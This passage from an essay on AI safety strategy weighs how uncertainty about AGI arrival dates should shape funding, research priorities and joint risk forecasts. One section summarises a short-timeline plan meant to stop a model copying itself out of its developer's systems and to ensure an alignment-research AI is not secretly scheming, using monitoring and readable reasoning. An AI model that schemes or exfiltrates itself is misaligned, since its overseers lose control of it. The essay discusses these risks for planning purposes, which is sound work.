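A funder who hears only that alignment is harder than expected can't tell whether to spend faster or save. Greater difficulty is a reason to spend faster if AGI is likely to arrive by 2030, but a reason to save if it is likely to arrive in 2040 or 2050, apparently because investments then have time to grow until they can fund enough preparation to reach the level where further preparation helps most.

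In every case the best spending rate was higher than the field's, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% a year at most. They seldom found it worthwhile to save for late arrival when the funder expected AGI soon. The exceptions were cases where the chance of success was very low in the near future and there was a good prospect of raising it within a few decades. A funder who expects late arrival may still need to spend quickly if influence over developers is getting more expensive and research can't replace it. Cook and Corlouer assumed that this influence loses half its value in under three years.

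The model has about forty inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It leaves out research funded by others. It also assumes that spending can't change when advanced AI arrives, so it can't compare funding safety research with paying to delay AI. Saving also turned out to be riskier than it looked. More than half of the $32 billion that the paper counted as the wider movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month.

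### Planning for early arrival

Some people have planned directly for early arrival instead of using the average. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagines a company that is sure it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by three months at most. Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, thought nobody had a good enough plan to give the company.

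His own sketch has two minimum goals. The company must prevent anyone from stealing its most capable model and the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. It must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. If the company meets both goals, it can use that AI to align its successors.

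Hobbhahn assumes no breakthroughs in alignment and no major new laws or treaties. He therefore prioritizes improving existing methods, such as monitoring what AI does, keeping its reasoning readable, and limiting the harm it could do if it were scheming. He would accept double the running costs to keep the reasoning readable. He wants fundamental research on interpretability and oversight to continue, but considers it too risky to rely on when AGI may be two or three years away.

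A commenter pointed out that this leaves out what governments could do. A plan built around government action would include demonstrating dangerous AI abilities, helping officials understand the risk in advance, and drafting agreements to use in a crisis. After the White House accord and the proposed pacing laws of 2026, that omission looks more serious than it did at the start of 2025.

Shah and colleagues call Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy "anytime" because it uses safety measures that can be added quickly and is meant to work whenever AGI arrives. They leave out foundational research that might take many years, although they say it could bring greater safety benefits. This is something like choosing project A in the earlier example and leaving project B to others. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer did the same, the world would be poorly prepared for a late arrival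 that needed project B.

The approach also handles uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive better than uncertainty about what kind of AI it will be. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep using today's basic methods, and they mostly weigh the evidence for that up to 2030. If progress stalled, both their measures and the danger would become less relevant. If a different kind of AI replaced today's, many of their plans would no longer be suitable. Such a change is more likely by 2045 than by 2028, so a plan that can start at any time may still fit early arrival best.

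### Should people concentrate on early arrival?

The best argument for concentrating on early arrival is that only people working now can prepare for it. If AGI comes in 2045, people will have had almost twenty more years to prepare, and governments will probably have spent far more on the problem. People today also know more about what AI would look like in 2028 than in 2045. Delaney notes that someone who wrongly prepares for early arrival has time to change plans, unlike someone who wrongly prepares for late arrival.

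The three-way example shows when this last argument holds. Suppose the funder pays for project A now and starts project B only if the early period passes without AGI. If project B loses nothing by waiting, this is always better than starting with B. If waiting weakens project B, the better choice depends on which view the funder holds.

| View | Share of its effect project B must keep for "A first, then B" to be better |
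|---|---|
| Date makes no difference | More than 50% |
| Early arrival is worse | Any share, even none |
| Late arrival is worse | More than 90% |

Training a generation of researchers, building a safety community in China and completing several rounds of theory probably can't wait, because most of their value comes from starting early, whereas writing a policy paper about the 2040s probably can. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of the field, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, the community's resources would grow to between 2.6 and 9 times their current size in ten years, so neglecting growth now would leave it with far fewer resources if AGI came late.

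Concentrating on early arrival has other drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt warned that if safety researchers seem confident that AI is coming soon and it doesn't, people may stop listening to them. Sarma and colleagues add that rules written in a hurry can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They also note that the harm from being unprepared for a disaster can justify almost any amount of spending if nothing limits the argument. They prefer investments that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as government experts who can test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can negotiate.

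Which arrival dates someone should focus on also depends on what they can contribute. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once should focus on the earliest dates, because they can probably reduce takeover risk most easily if AI arrives then. It also concludes that funders should focus closer to 2035, since new projects need time before they can use large sums well, and that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should focus on 2045. Delaney recommends that the field as a whole focus on about the 30th percentile of possible arrival dates, but that school students look further ahead and people in AI companies less far.

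A student choosing between long training and starting work now can apply the same calculation. Suppose training would let them remove three times as large a share of the risk, but only if AGI comes late, while starting now would remove the same share at either date. Training is then worth 1.5 times as much as starting now if the risk is the same at either date, half as much if early arrival is riskier, and 2.5 times as much if late arrival is riskier. The student can't choose between them from the median date and the overall risk alone.

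These arguments make a good case for putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, especially for people who are ready to do that work. But they aren't a reason to stop work that takes a long time and has to begin now.

### Reacting to news about dates

News that AGI is likely to come sooner should change a decision only if it raises the probability of early arrival past the point where another option becomes better. If the date makes no difference to the risk, project A becomes a better choice than project B once early arrival is more than 67% likely. The threshold is 29% if early arrival is riskier and 91% if late arrival is riskier. Even a large shift in the forecast, from 40% to 60%, wouldn't change the choice of project in any of these cases.

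Cook (2022) finds a similar pattern in a follow-up to the spending model, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. The paper considers a funder who is unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one of 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong forecast could raise the discounted chance of success by 20–40% by switching to the other and adjusting its spending. When confidence in either forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, adjusting spending gained little or nothing.

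If these forecasts are given equal weight, the combined median is 2030, and the middle half of the probability runs from 2026 to 2041. A plan made only for 2030 would not cover most of that range.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing triggers in advance for revising assumptions about late arrival, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers concern the date. A planner also needs triggers for the risk at each date, such as models' reasoning becoming unreadable or a safety method failing on a new generation of models. The same news can affect both the date and the risk, so a funder who updates only the date may choose the wrong project.

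### When separate forecasts are enough

Some decisions don't need a joint forecast. If a project removes the same share of the risk at every date, its value is that share multiplied by the overall risk. For example, a project C that always removes a tenth of the risk lowers a 30% risk by three percentage points on all three views. Of two such projects, the one that removes the larger share is better whatever the overall risk is.

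Project C is also never worse than project A, which helps just as much if AI arrives early but not at all if it arrives late. But choosing between C and B requires a joint forecast, because B is better if more than half of the overall risk comes from late arrival.

A funder can also choose using only the separate forecasts if one date is likely enough. With a 90% chance of early arrival and the same 30% overall risk, the probability of early catastrophe is between 20% and 30%, by the bounds given earlier. Project A then lowers the overall risk by two to three percentage points, and project B lowers it by two at most. The funder can choose A without knowing more about how the risk depends on the date.

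Before making a detailed joint forecast, a planner can calculate the best and worst case for each option from existing forecasts. More detail is useful only if the resulting ranges overlap in a way that could change the choice.

### A template for reporting a joint forecast

A useful joint forecast fits on half a page. It begins with definitions so that other people can compare it with their own forecasts. The entries here are invented.

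| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | December 2026 |
| Event | First AI, released or not, that can do 90% of non-physical jobs as well as a professional |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent loss of human control through misalignment, within 20 years of that event |
| Assumed policy | No deliberate slowdown beyond current laws |

The forecast itself needs one row for each period and one for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

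| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Probability of both | Risk if a treaty delays AGI until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 40% | 40% | 16% | Not applicable |
| 2035–2060 | 40% | 20% | 8% | 30% |
| After 2060 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | | 25% | |

The last column should name a specific policy. In this example, a treaty that moved ten points of probability from before 2035 to 2035–2060 would lower the overall risk by one point. Someone with only the third column would expect it to fall by two points.
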